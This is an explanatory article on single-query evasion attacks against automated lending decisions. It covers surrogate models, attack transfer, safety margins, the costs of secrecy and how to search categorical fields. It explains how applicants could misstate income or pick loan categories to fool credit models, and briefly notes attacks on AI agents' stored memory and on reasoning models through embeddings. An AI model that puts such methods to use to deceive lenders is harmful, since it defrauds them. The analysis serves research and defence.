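# Single-query evasion attacks on lending and other one-attempt automated decisions

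## What a single-query evasion attack is

A single-query evasion attack is an attempt to get a wrong decision from a machine-learning classifier by submitting one altered input, prepared without any earlier trial on that classifier. Like other evasion attacks, it changes the input to a trained classifier, not the classifier itself. Early research on evasion dealt with spam and malware. Spammers disguised the words that set off filters, and *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could search systematically for changes that would get malicious PDF files past a detector. Attacks were then most often tested on image recognition. Researchers later turned to tables of mixed fields such as income, postcode and loan purpose, the form most credit data take. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*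 (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on models that use such tables, in fields that include credit scoring, fraud detection and network intrusion.

A spammer can open an account with a mail provider and test a message until it gets through. A loan applicant usually can't test applications this way, because a lender that ties each application to a verified identity gives each person only one decision. Anyone who wants to fool the lender's model therefore has to develop the attack beforehand using something other than that model.

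### One application, from form to decision

LendingClub, a US lending platform whose loan records researchers use widely, is a convenient example. *Regulation of P2P Lending* (Lo, 2016) describes how such platforms work. The borrower registers and fills in a form, the platform gives the loan a quality score, and individual lenders decide whether to fund it using a mixture of verified and unverified data. In a fully automated version, a threshold replaces the lenders' decisions, and the system approves any application that scores above it.

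The fields behind the score have different origins, and an applicant has a different hold on each.

| Field | Origin of the value | The applicant's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | Applicant's statement | Direct |
| Loan purpose | Applicant's choice of category | Direct |
| Zip code, first three digits | Applicant's statement | Direct |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Debt payments divided by stated income | Through stated income, or by paying off debt |
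| Card balances and utilisation | Card accounts | By paying down or running up balances |
| Late payments, past two years | Credit file | None at the time of applying |
| Loan grade and interest rate | Lender | Indirect at most |

The data dictionary hosted by the R Project describes annual income as self-reported, and *Lending club*, an older copy, says the zip code also comes from the application form. Late payments come from the borrower's credit file, according to LendingClub's field definitions. The applicant does not handle that file, and in LendingClub's *Borrower Credit Profile Authorization* only consents to the company using consumer reports to verify identity and make credit decisions.

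The debt-to-income ratio depends only partly on what the applicant enters. Suppose an applicant pays $1,200 a month on debts and states an income of $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. The ratio is 24 per cent. If the applicant states $72,000 instead, the ratio falls to 20 per cent with the same debt payments, so changing one entry on the form changes two inputs to the model, the income and the ratio.

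A mutable feature is an input field that the applicant can change or misstate. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used about 396,000 LendingClub loans and treated six fields as mutable: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, revolving utilisation, loan purpose and zip code. The paper describes the threat as applicants altering self-reported inputs, but the list also includes revolving balance and utilisation, which a lender would ordinarily read from the credit file. An applicant can't change these by entering a different number, but can change them by paying off a card the month before applying. The fields held fixed include some that the lender produced, such as LendingClub's sub-grade, coded from 1 to 35, so the models used an earlier score as an input.

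The lender approves an application if its score s(x) is at least the threshold t, where x is the complete set of fields. The target model is the one that computes s for the real decision, and the margin, s(x) − t, is the amount by which an application clears the threshold. An attacker who does not have s can train a surrogate model, with its own score ŝ, on other loan data and test unlimited altered applications on it. The attack transfers if an application that the surrogate approves also wins approval from the target. The section on theory covers the mathematics of how often that should happen.

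Preparing the attack then becomes an optimisation problem. Biggio and colleagues set it up for malware, where the attacker wants a low score; turned round for a loan, it reads:

maximise ŝ(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here x′ is the altered application, which may differ from x only in mutable features, d measures how much the applicant has changed, and d_max is the most the applicant can change. The attacker maximises the score instead of stopping at the first x′ that reaches the threshold, because an input that only just crosses fails if the defender raises the threshold slightly. A wide margin also helps an attacker with a single attempt because the surrogate's score is an estimate and may be wrong.

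Biggio and colleagues point out that pushing the surrogate's score as high as possible can backfire. The surrogate is less reliable where its training data contain few examples, so a high score there may not carry over to the target. They therefore add a second term to the attacker's objective that rewards resemblance to known legitimate cases. This makes the surrogate's score more trustworthy, but the attacker has to make more changes to reach the same score. In lending, the altered application should look like the applications of people who repaid.

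### What the attacker may ask of the target

A white-box attacker has access to the target model, including its gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes with each field. For a linear scorecard, the gradient is the list of weights. This attacker can compute the outcome of any application without querying the lender. Few applicants have this access, but a lender's own testers do. Dyrmishi and colleagues class white-box attacks as the worst case.

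A query-based attacker doesn't have the model but can submit many versions of an input, adjusting each one based on the last answer. The answer may be a full set of scores or only a yes or no, which is enough for some methods. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) tested two of these methods in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. Both start with a drastic change that produces the wrong decision, then move the input gradually back towards the original, querying the target to check that the decision still holds. The researchers capped one of the two, the boundary attack, at 3,000 iterations, but no lender would accept 3,000 applications from one person.

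A single-query attacker has no access to the model and no trial runs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, calls this setting "no interactive access" and rates it the most challenging of all. The attacker has to learn from the surrogate everything a query-based attacker would learn from the target (which fields matter, where the threshold lies, whether the last change helped or hurt). If the surrogate is wrong on any of these points, the attacker finds out only from the refusal and, unlike a query-based attacker, cannot then correct the application and try again.

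Card fraud falls between the two. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a card thief has no separate testing phase, because every trial is a real transaction and the thief may lose use of the card after a failed one. But the thief can move on to the next stolen card and apply what they learned from the failure, so they need to learn quickly from a limited number of attempts. A loan applicant gets only one attempt, but knows their own credit history, whereas Lunghi and colleagues assume that the thief cannot see the cardholder's past transactions.

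Itzhakev and colleagues measured how much less often attacks succeed when limited to one query, though not on loans. They attacked four kinds of tree-based model with unlimited queries and then with one, using a neural network as the surrogate in the single-query attacks. On a set of Twitter accounts and a set of intensive-care records, the query-based attacks succeeded about 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and the single-query attacks about 3 to 86 per cent. Most of that spread on the Twitter data came from how the attack chose which fields to alter. Choosing at random gave a success rate of at most 14 per cent, while choosing by estimated importance gave 20 to 86 per cent. On a third dataset, of video transmissions, the query-based attacks succeeded only 53 to 83 per cent of the time against two of the target models, and the single-query attacks about 50 per cent, so the gap was small for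 one method and considerable for the other.

The test conditions behind these figures favoured the single-query attacker in some respects. Itzhakev and colleagues assumed surrogate data from the same distribution as the target's training data, with the same features in the same order. They also attacked only inputs that both models had classified correctly, and the attacker could change 109 of 115 features in the Twitter data, compared with six fields in the LendingClub study. Still, limiting the attacker to one query does not reduce the success rate to zero. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers, using surrogates trained on small amounts of data and no queries. It argues that keeping the model and its training data secret and rationing queries is no longer an adequate defence. However, an image attacker can usually alter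 every pixel, so the warning applies only partly to lending.

### Improving, misstating and exploiting

Three hypothetical applicants each fall just short of a lender's approval threshold. Ana spends six months paying off her credit cards. Ben reports an income of $72,000 when he earns $60,000. Carla has trained a surrogate of the lender's model and noticed that one loan purpose raises the score far more than repayment records justify. That purpose and another describe her loan equally well, so she picks the one that scores higher.

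One test of whether an applicant is exploiting the classifier is to replace the lender's model with a perfect forecaster who works from the same stated facts. Ana would still gain, and deservedly, since she has become a better risk. Ben would also gain, because the forecaster would reason correctly from the false income he stated. Carla would gain nothing, so only she is exploiting the classifier itself. A better model would stop her, but it would help less against Ben, because the lender would still need a way to check his income.

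Real cases mix the two. An applicant may slightly overstate their income because a surrogate model's output jumps at exactly that point. This is a misstatement, but it works only because the model is too sensitive to a small change. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a similar example from fraud detection, in which changing an amount from 100 to 101 euros switches the model's classification of a transaction from fraudulent to legitimate. They contrast this with changing employment status from "employed" to "unemployed", which also alters a single field but describes a different borrower, whom a lender might rightly refuse.

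Research on algorithmic recourse, the advice that a refused applicant can act on, has drawn a precise line between improvement and gaming. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models an action a as having two effects. It changes the applicant's features by Δx = G_xᵀa and the true outcome, such as ability to repay, by Δy = G_yᵀa, where the matrices G_x and G_y encode the causal relationships. Reducing debt changes both, whereas opening dummy card accounts to raise a credit score changes only the features. Gaming does not require lying, since the dummy accounts really exist and appear truthfully on the credit file.

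With a linear score and quadratic costs, the action that gains the most for its cost is a* = (κ/2)C⁻¹G_x w, where w holds the model's weights, C the costs of the changes, and κ sets how strongly people respond. G_y does not appear in the formula, so whether an action improves the ability to repay does not affect whether it is worthwhile for the applicant, unless the lender chooses the weights with that in mind. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe recommending an action that brings acceptance without improvement as recommending "fooling the predictor". Using the formula requires knowing w. In recourse, the lender knows w and gives the advice. A single-query attacker has to use the surrogate's weights, which may not be close to w.

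The distinction also affects how to read laboratory results. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks they surveyed assume the true label stays the same when the input changes. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph with a few altered pixels, but less so for card utilisation. When Niewzwaag and colleagues lower that number for a borrower who defaulted, the record is still labelled "defaulted", and an approval counts as a successful attack. If the borrower had actually paid down the card, the risk might also have fallen and the approval might have been correct. The simulation cannot distinguish between Ana's, Ben's and Carla's cases.

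### Two meanings of "single query"

Part of the confusion over the term comes from counting queries differently for the same attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who issues zero queries, because it counts only those made while preparing the input. Itzhakev and colleagues count the submission itself, so they arrive at one.

A more serious ambiguity is whether the queries used to train a surrogate count. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack without a large training set. The attackers invented inputs, sent them to the target and trained a surrogate on the labels that came back. Each round roughly doubles the set of inputs, so six rounds would turn 100 starting images into 6,400. The finished adversarial examples then go to the target without further adjustment. They succeeded 84 per cent of the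 time against a model hosted by MetaMind, 96 per cent against Amazon's and 89 per cent against Google's. This last step is easily described as a one-shot attack, although the target had already labelled many inputs by then. An applicant who tried the same thing would have to file thousands of loan applications first.

In the strict sense, the attacker never queries the target before the real submission. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) formalizes this version. The attacker knows only the general class of models the target belongs to and has a dataset similar to its training data, so the attacker must find inputs that work against the whole class. Strict attacks can have low success rates. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an attack on the image-recognition service Clarifai that built its surrogate models without querying the service, and only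 18 per cent of its examples transferred.

The gap between 18 per cent and 84 per cent or more doesn't cleanly measure how much queries help, because the attacks had different goals. The Clarifai attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce one particular wrong label out of many, while Papernot and colleagues accepted any wrong label. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so this distinction doesn't apply to a refused applicant, and neither figure can be used directly as a success rate for lending.

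Both senses can appear in the same paper. Biggio and colleagues let their limited-knowledge attacker train the surrogate on true labels from an independent source, but add that labels from the target would be better where the attacker can get them. Hybrid attacks start from a surrogate and use queries to refine either the surrogate or the input. For a system that allows one attempt, the important detail in any study is therefore who labelled the surrogate's training data. If the labels record whether past borrowers repaid or defaulted, the result bears on a single-query attack in the strict sense, but if they came from the target, the attacker had already made many queries.

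Queries are counted per attacker, and the attacker may not be the applicant. A broker who files applications for 200 clients sees 200 decisions, although each client gets only one.

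## Theory: how well an unseen classifier can be predicted

An applicant who knew the lender's model would look for the cheapest change that lifts the score to the threshold, and would make it if approval were worth the cost. A single-query attacker has to choose among changes whose effect on the lender's score is uncertain. Let V be the value of approval to the attacker, and c(x, x′) the cost of turning the true application x into the altered one x′, in the same unit. The attacker's problem is then:

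maximise V · P[s(x′) ≥ t] − c(x, x′)

The probability P covers every model and threshold the lender might have, each weighted by how likely the attacker thinks it is. The cost includes money, such as the cash needed to pay down a card, and the risk of exposure if the change is a misstatement. The simpler problem in the previous section, maximising the surrogate's score within a limit on changes, leaves out the uncertainty and the cost of changes within the limit.

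### From one surrogate to a whole class of models

Early work replaced the unknown model with a single estimate of it. Biggio and colleagues assumed a limited-knowledge attacker who knows the classifier's type and the features it uses, and can collect data from the same distribution as its training data, but does not know the training data themselves or the fitted model. In their test on PDF malware, attacks prepared on surrogate models trained on 100 files evaded the detector only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge.

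Those surrogates learned from the target's own labels, which a strict single-query attacker can't obtain. According to a footnote, the true labels gave similar results because the targets had classified almost all the files correctly. In lending, the true labels are records of who repaid, and they are a poorer substitute for the lender's decisions because credit models misjudge many borrowers.

The malware test also shows why a rough estimate of the classifier can be enough. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear classifier, adding five to ten keywords almost always defeated it. The attack raises the feature with the largest weight to its limit, then moves to the next, so an attacker can succeed by knowing the signs of the weights and roughly how they rank. An applicant facing a linear scorecard would need to know little else except how hard each change is to make.

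*Adversarial Example Games* drops the single estimate and considers a whole class F of possible targets. An attack generator g produces altered inputs, while a classifier f from the class learns to label those inputs correctly:

max over g, min over f in F, of E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

Here y is the true label, z is a random number that lets the generator vary its attacks, ℓ is the classifier's loss, and g may not move any input further than a fixed distance ε. This is a pessimistic version of the attacker's problem because the attacker prepares for the hardest target in the class, whereas the probability P is an average over the likely ones.

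The main theorem shows that the game has an equilibrium, so a best distribution of attacks exists and has a guaranteed minimum effect on every classifier in the class F. The theorem assumes that the loss, the distance and F are convex and that the generator has unlimited capacity. The class of linear classifiers with fixed features is convex, as is the class of all measurable functions, but the class of neural networks with a given architecture is not.

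For logistic regression, if the attacker may change each feature by up to ε, the best attack is g*(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w*), where w* holds the weights of the classifier that best withstands such attacks. The attack uses only the signs of these weights, so for a borrower who will default (y = −1), it moves every mutable field by the full ε in the direction that raises the score.

The guarantee concerns the average loss over a dataset, so it doesn't give an individual loan applicant a probability of approval. It also weakens as the class of possible classifiers grows, so an attacker who knows less about the type of model is guaranteed less. To get their most effective attacks, the researchers had to narrow the class by favouring classifiers that also perform well on ordinary data.

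Their experiments, now six years old, used small images. On a standard set of colour photographs, the attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the target's architecture but had different training images. Against a model hardened by adversarial training, they raised the error rate only from 12.9 to 21.6 per cent.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* studied an attacker who has at most 20 images with which to train each surrogate. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images overfits, and attacks prepared on it left eight well-known image classifiers with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. The researchers then trained networks to redraw each image as a typical member of its class, which makes the network learn features that generalise. Attacks prepared on these surrogates cut the average accuracy to 31 per cent, lower than the 36 per cent achieved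 with a surrogate trained on the targets' own 1.2 million images.

An applicant can probably find plenty of data, since large sets of loan records are public, but those records come from some other lender, period or group of borrowers. In their survey of image attacks, Suya and colleagues found no work on attackers who cannot query the target but have plenty of data that partly match the target's, although they consider this situation common in practice. They also cite evidence that attacks succeed much less often when the two sets of data barely overlap. Published success rates therefore mostly describe attackers with better-matched data than a loan applicant would have.

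### How much margin one attempt needs

A small calculation shows how errors in the surrogate affect the chance of approval. Suppose the lender's score equals the surrogate's score plus a normally distributed error with mean b and standard deviation σ. If the altered application clears the threshold by m on the surrogate, then:

P(approval) = Φ((m + b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the chances are as follows.

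| Margin on the surrogate | No bias (b = 0) | Bias against the applicant (b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 84% |

An application that only just reaches the threshold on the surrogate has an even chance of approval by the lender. A margin of one standard deviation raises the chance to 84 per cent, but a bias of the same size cancels the gain. Such a bias could arise if the surrogate's data came from a more lenient lender. Collecting more of the same data reduces random error but not the bias, and an attacker who never sees the lender's decisions cannot measure the bias directly.

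The best margin also depends on cost. Suppose approval is worth V and each extra unit of score costs k. Without bias, the attacker should keep adding margin until the next small step costs as much as it adds in expected value, which happens at:

m = σ · √(2 ln(V / (kσ√(2π))))

If V = 1, k = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the best margin is 0.83 and the chance of approval is 95 per cent. With a worse surrogate, where σ = 1, the attacker makes a larger change because the best margin rises to 1.18, but the chance of approval still falls to 88 per cent.

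An attacker who can probe the target avoids most of this safety margin. Suppose an applicant's true application falls 0.5 short of the threshold on the surrogate. With σ = 0.5, the single-query attacker raises the score by 1.33, of which 0.83 is the safety margin. An attacker with free trials could stop as soon as the lender approved, so the average increase needed would be only 0.54. The single attempt therefore takes about two and a half times as much change, which in lending means paying down more debt or making a larger false claim.

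Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, likewise pushed their attacks as far past the boundary as the limit on changes allowed. But a smaller margin can be better where the surrogate is more reliable. A margin of 1 where σ = 1 gives an 84 per cent chance of success, while a margin of 0.75 where σ = 0.5 gives 93 per cent. This is a reason to favour inputs that resemble known legitimate ones, as Biggio and colleagues did by adding a term to their attack. In their malware test, the term made attacks on linear classifiers less successful, because following the score alone already worked and imitating legitimate inputs used up some of the allowed changes. The term helped against neural networks, whose scores were nearly flat far from the boundary and gave the attack no direction to follow.

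### Why the real chances are lower

The figures in the table assume that the surrogate's error is independent of its score. That would be reasonable for an application picked at random, but the attacker picks the one with the highest surrogate score out of many. This selection favors applications that the lender would rate highly, but also applications that the surrogate overrates.

Suppose an attacker compares 20 altered applications, each of which would fall 0.1 short of the lender's threshold. The surrogate's scores differ from the true ones by independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.5. On average, the largest of 20 such errors is 0.93, so the best-looking application appears to clear the threshold by 0.83. The formula above would give it a 95 per cent chance of approval, even though the lender would refuse all 20.

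The example is exaggerated in one respect, because similar applications tend to share the same error, and a handful of mutable fields may not offer 20 independent chances to be wrong. However, an automated search can compare thousands of combinations. Biggio and colleagues suggest averaging the output of several surrogates, which would cancel some of the random error but not the errors the surrogates share because they were all trained on the same loan records.

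Demontis and colleagues illustrate the problem by plotting the attacker's objective for two surrogates. The complex surrogate's curve has many small peaks that depend on its particular training data, so an attack that climbs one of them can fail even against the same type of model trained on a different sample. The simpler surrogate's curve is smoother, and its peak is more likely to lie near a peak in the target's curve.

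### When an attack transfers

Demontis and colleagues turned these observations into three measurable conditions. Their attacker is a single-query attacker in the strict sense, but knows which features the target uses. For a small change, or for a model that is close to linear, the effect on the target's score depends on its gradient. If the attacker moves a distance ε in the direction that the surrogate's gradient recommends, the lender's score changes by approximately:

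Δs = ε · ‖∇s‖ · cos θ

The length of the target's gradient, ‖∇s‖, measures how sharply the lender's score responds to changes in the application, and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker with full knowledge has θ = 0 and gains the full ε‖∇s‖, so cos θ is the share of this white-box gain that an attacker still gets when using the surrogate.

Suppose an applicant can change two fields, the lender's gradient over them is (0.6, 0.8), in units that make the fields comparable, and ε = 1. A surrogate with gradient (0.8, 0.6) ranks the two fields in the wrong order but still delivers 96 per cent of the possible gain. A surrogate that responds only to the first field delivers 60 per cent. If the surrogate has the wrong sign on the second field, with gradient (0.6, −0.8), the attack lowers the lender's score by 0.28. In lending, only the mutable fields count,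 so a surrogate could predict defaults well from the credit file and still predict poorly how the lender's score responds to the few fields an applicant can change.

The length of the gradient measures the target's own vulnerability and doesn't depend on the surrogate. It tends to be smaller in regularised models, which are penalised for complexity during training. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, with similar accuracy, on images of the digits 8 and 9. In every case, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. They warn that the comparison holds only within one type of model, so a lender can't use gradient length to decide whether a scorecard is safer than a neural network.

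The third condition is the variance of the surrogate's loss, or how much it would change if the attacker had drawn a different training sample. Simpler surrogates usually vary less, which makes them better for preparing attacks even when the target is complex. Consistent with this, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks on image models transferred better from surrogates with less training than usual, and attributed this to a smoother loss with fewer local peaks.

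An applicant might therefore do better with a plain logistic regression than with a more complex surrogate that predicts defaults slightly better. But a simple surrogate can also be less aligned with the lender's model. If the lender's model rewards a low card balance only for people with a long credit history, a surrogate that treats the two fields separately will recommend the wrong change to some applicants. The theory identifies both effects but does not determine which is larger for a given lender.

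Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on digits, Android malware and faces, none of which resembles a loan application with six mutable fields. The gradient formula also assumes that fields can change by small amounts, but a category such as loan purpose can't. The next section covers the search problem this creates.

### What secrecy costs the lender

Attacks take more effort and are less reliable when the attacker is uncertain about the model, so secrecy may help a lender. But Ghalme, Nair and colleagues argue in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) that it can also make the lender's own decisions worse.

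In their model, each applicant values approval 2 units more than refusal, and will change their features if they can get approved that way at a cost of less than 2 units. The lender expects this and sets a higher bar, so that reaching it is just worthwhile for creditworthy applicants but not for others. Applicants respond to the lender's classifier f if it is published. If f is secret, they form an estimate f̂ from m examples of other people's features and decisions, and respond to that.

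Let h(x) be the correct decision for applicant x, and let Δ_f̂(x) be the application that this person submits after responding to f̂. The lender's error is then:

err(f, f̂) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))]

The price of opacity is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f), the extra error the lender makes because applicants respond to an estimate of its model. If it is positive, the lender would have decided more accurately by publishing the model.

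A one-dimensional example shows how large the price can be. Suppose creditworthiness x follows a standard normal distribution, people with x ≥ 0 deserve approval, and each unit of improvement in the visible score costs 1. The lender sets the threshold at 2. If the threshold is public, everyone from 0 to 2 raises their score to 2 and is approved, nobody below 0 can afford to, and the lender makes no errors.

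If the threshold is secret and applicants guess 1.9, almost everyone between 0 and 2 moves to 1.9, and the few already between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are. The lender refuses them all, 48 per cent of the population, although the true and estimated classifiers disagree about only 0.6 per cent of unaltered applications. If applicants guess 2.1 instead, the lender wrongly refuses only the 4 per cent between 0 and 0.1, who think they cannot reach the threshold. Guessing low does far more damage than guessing high, for the same reason that a single-query attacker needs a margin.

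Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set, E, as the people whose decision depends on whether they respond to f or f̂. They prove that everyone in E would be approved under a public model and refused under a secret one. With the classifier held fixed, secrecy therefore never gets an additional gamer approved. It leads to the refusal of some people who deserve refusal and some who deserve approval. The price of opacity is the share of people wrongly refused because of secrecy minus the share rightly refused because of it.

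This gives a sufficient condition for secrecy to hurt the lender:

P(E) > 2 · err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁

Here f\* is the best classifier when applicants know the model, and ε₁ is the additional error of the lender's actual classifier. Secrecy can correct only mistakes the lender would have made under a public model, so the share of applicants who are undeserving and stopped by it can't exceed the lender's error rate, err(f\*, f\*) + ε₁. If E contains a share of applicants more than twice that rate, most of the people in it must be creditworthy.

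The condition is hard for a realistic lender to meet. A classifier that is wrong 16 per cent of the time would meet it only if secrecy changed the decision for more than 32 per cent of applicants. Below that level, secrecy can still hurt the lender, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Secrecy can also help the lender. In one of the paper's simulated populations, a mixture of two normal distributions, the price of opacity stays negative however many examples applicants see.

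To test the idea on loans, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. They simulated how applicants would alter six features, including available credit, card utilisation and the amount requested. The lender used a published algorithm designed to withstand gaming. When applicants knew the model, its accuracy was close to the 84 per cent that a simple linear classifier achieved on unaltered data. When they had to learn it from a few examples, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the drop was still about 4 points.

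The simulated changes show why the loss persists. With 128 examples, some applicants moved in the right direction and others in seemingly arbitrary ones. With 1,024 examples, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary. Applicants in the main experiment make the easiest change that their estimate of the classifier would accept, which leaves no margin for error. More cautious applicants would presumably fall short less often, but they would have to change more.

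Secrecy also affected applicants unequally. When people had few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public model. In another simulation, each person learned from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One user would have been approved with her true features. Because the lender had refused nearly all her contacts, she concluded that she had to change her application, and was refused as a result.

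The Prosper results are limited evidence about single-query attacks. The experiment counts applicants as creditworthy if the platform graded them B or better, so it measures agreement with an earlier score, not repayment. The applicants also learn from the target's decisions about other people. They file no trial applications, but they know more than an attacker who has only another lender's repayment records. An attacker with a worse estimate of the classifier would probably gain less from gaming, and a creditworthy applicant with an equally poor estimate would be more likely to make a harmful change.

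The comparison also assumes that the secretive lender trains its classifier as if everyone could see it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict how applicants will respond to a secret model could account for those responses in training, and learn a robust classifier much as it would if the model were public. In practice, the lender would have to find out what applicants believe about its model, including what they infer from the reasons it gives for refusals.

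## Why continuous embeddings are easier to search than discrete inputs

An attacker can adjust a numerical field, such as income, in small steps. The surrogate's gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker moves the application slightly that way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each round takes about as long as scoring the application a few times, even if it changes hundreds of fields at once.

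Loan purpose is a discrete input, so it can't be changed in small steps. An applicant can choose debt consolidation or home improvement, but nothing in between. To represent the choice as numbers, a model usually starts with a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. Many neural networks then replace each option with an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training.

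The embedding space is continuous, and the network can compute a score for any point in it, including points between "debt consolidation" and "home improvement" that match no entry on the form. This makes the offline search easier because an attacker can follow the gradient. But applicants can submit only form fields, so the attacker must convert the result back into a valid application, and the advantage may disappear in that step.

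### How many applications there are to try

A form with ten fields and 20 options in each allows 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, different applications. A surrogate that scored a million applications per second would need almost four months to score them all. Only 190 applications differ from the applicant's true application in exactly one field (ten fields with 19 alternatives each), and a single gradient estimates the effect of each of these 190 changes.

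The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of searching discrete inputs for an attacker who can change only a few fields. There are about 840,000 ways to change up to three of the ten fields, and the same surrogate could score them all in under a second. In the LendingClub study, only two of the six mutable fields were categories. With 14 loan purposes and at most 1,000 three-digit zip prefixes, an attacker could try every combination.

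An additive scorecard is easy to search even if every field can change. Each option adds a fixed number of points to the score, so the attacker can pick the best option in each field separately. This takes 200 look-ups, no matter how many complete applications are possible. If only three fields can change, the attacker picks the three with the most points to gain.

Interactions between fields make discrete inputs hard to search. Suppose a model adds 2 points if the loan is for home improvement and the applicant is a homeowner, but subtracts 0.3 if only one of these is true. For an applicant who currently states neither, each change alone lowers the score, so a search that tries one field at a time stops immediately. Trying all 16,245 pairs of changes would find the gain. If the bonus depended on five fields, there would be about 620 million sets of changes to try.

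Gradient search can miss the same bonus because the score falls in both directions from the starting point, so small steps lead away from the combination that earns the bonus. In a continuous space, choosing each step takes little computation, but the steps may not lead to the highest score.

*MEMSAD* (2026), which concerns attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, draws the contrast formally. It claims that an attacker can solve the embedding version in polynomial time within one activation region, a part of the space where the network behaves as a single linear function. The version restricted to real tokens (words or parts of words) is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But the polynomial-time result covers only one region, and a network can have a huge number of them. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so it doesn't make a short form with a few drop-down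 lists hard to search.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The previous section's formula for small changes also gives an estimate for a swap. Replacing option a with option b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b. If ∇s is the gradient with respect to that embedding, the estimated change in the score is:

Δs ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇s

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the same estimate to choose which letter of a text to replace. It computes the score and its gradient once, then compares every possible replacement by simple arithmetic. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to run the classifier separately for each replacement.

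Suppose a field has three options with embeddings A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The applicant's true value is A, and the gradient there is (0.4, 0.9). Switching to B should raise the score by 0.4, and switching to C should raise it by 0.9. If the attacker could move to any point within a distance of 1 from A, the best move would be along the gradient to (0.41, 0.91), which would raise the score by √(0.4² + 0.9²) = 0.985. No option has that embedding, so the best valid choice is C, which achieves 91 per cent of the continuous gain.

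The loss is small because C lies close to the direction of the gradient. With a gradient of (0.7, 0.7), the best unit step would gain 0.99, but switching to B or C would gain only 0.7. With a gradient of (−0.4, −0.9), the best unit step would still gain 0.985, but all of that gain would be lost on conversion, because B and C would both lower the score and the applicant should keep A.

The attack can still work even if the lender's embeddings look nothing like the surrogate's. Two networks can place the same options at different coordinates and still have each swap change the output by the same amount, because the differences in their gradients offset the differences in coordinates.

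The formula is also less reliable for a swap than for a small step, because a swap moves the embedding further. Suppose the score changes by 0.9z − 0.7z² as the embedding moves a distance z from A towards C. The slope at A is still 0.9, but the full jump to C (z = 1) gains only 0.2, less than the 0.4 from B if the estimate for B is accurate. An attacker can guard against this by using the gradient to make a shortlist and then scoring each shortlisted application on the surrogate.

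### Three ways back to valid inputs

An attacker can round the result of a continuous search to the nearest valid value, use the gradient only to rank valid swaps, or replace each choice with a set of probabilities and sample from them after the search.

Snapping to the nearest option is the simplest method. In the example with three options, the best unit step ends nearest to C, so snapping recovers the gain of 0.9. But a step of 0.4 in the same direction ends at (0.16, 0.37), which is closest to A, so snapping leaves the application unchanged. The same happens with any step in that direction shorter than about 0.55.

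The distances in real models can be much less favourable. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the gaps between the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model. Even the smallest gap was 30 times the size of the continuous perturbation the paper studied, which was 0.001. When *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped altered embeddings back to the nearest token, it recovered the original token every time, although the alterations had substantially changed the model's internal representations. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that converting an optimised embedding to the nearest valid token cancelled its effect.

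Snapping works better if the attacker does it throughout the search. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) first listed permitted replacements for each word, such as synonyms and plausible typing errors. After each gradient step, it chose the permitted word closest to the altered embedding. Replacing fewer than 5 per cent of the words cut a review classifier's accuracy from 70.6 to 2.4 per cent. These were white-box attacks, so the researchers could check each valid text against the target classifier.

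Ranking swaps by gradient avoids snapping because every candidate is already valid. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partly altered texts, computes a new gradient for each and uses it to choose the next change. With a beam of five and three changes, an attacker would need about 15 gradients. Scoring all 190 swaps for each text instead would take about 2,850 evaluations. Such exhaustive scoring is still trivial for a loan form, but not for a long text with thousands of possible words in each position.

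When the attacker could change letters, the method made a news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence on more than 90 per cent of the texts. When the researchers replaced whole words, they required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. This left few words to choose from, and they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the sentences that the classifier had got right.

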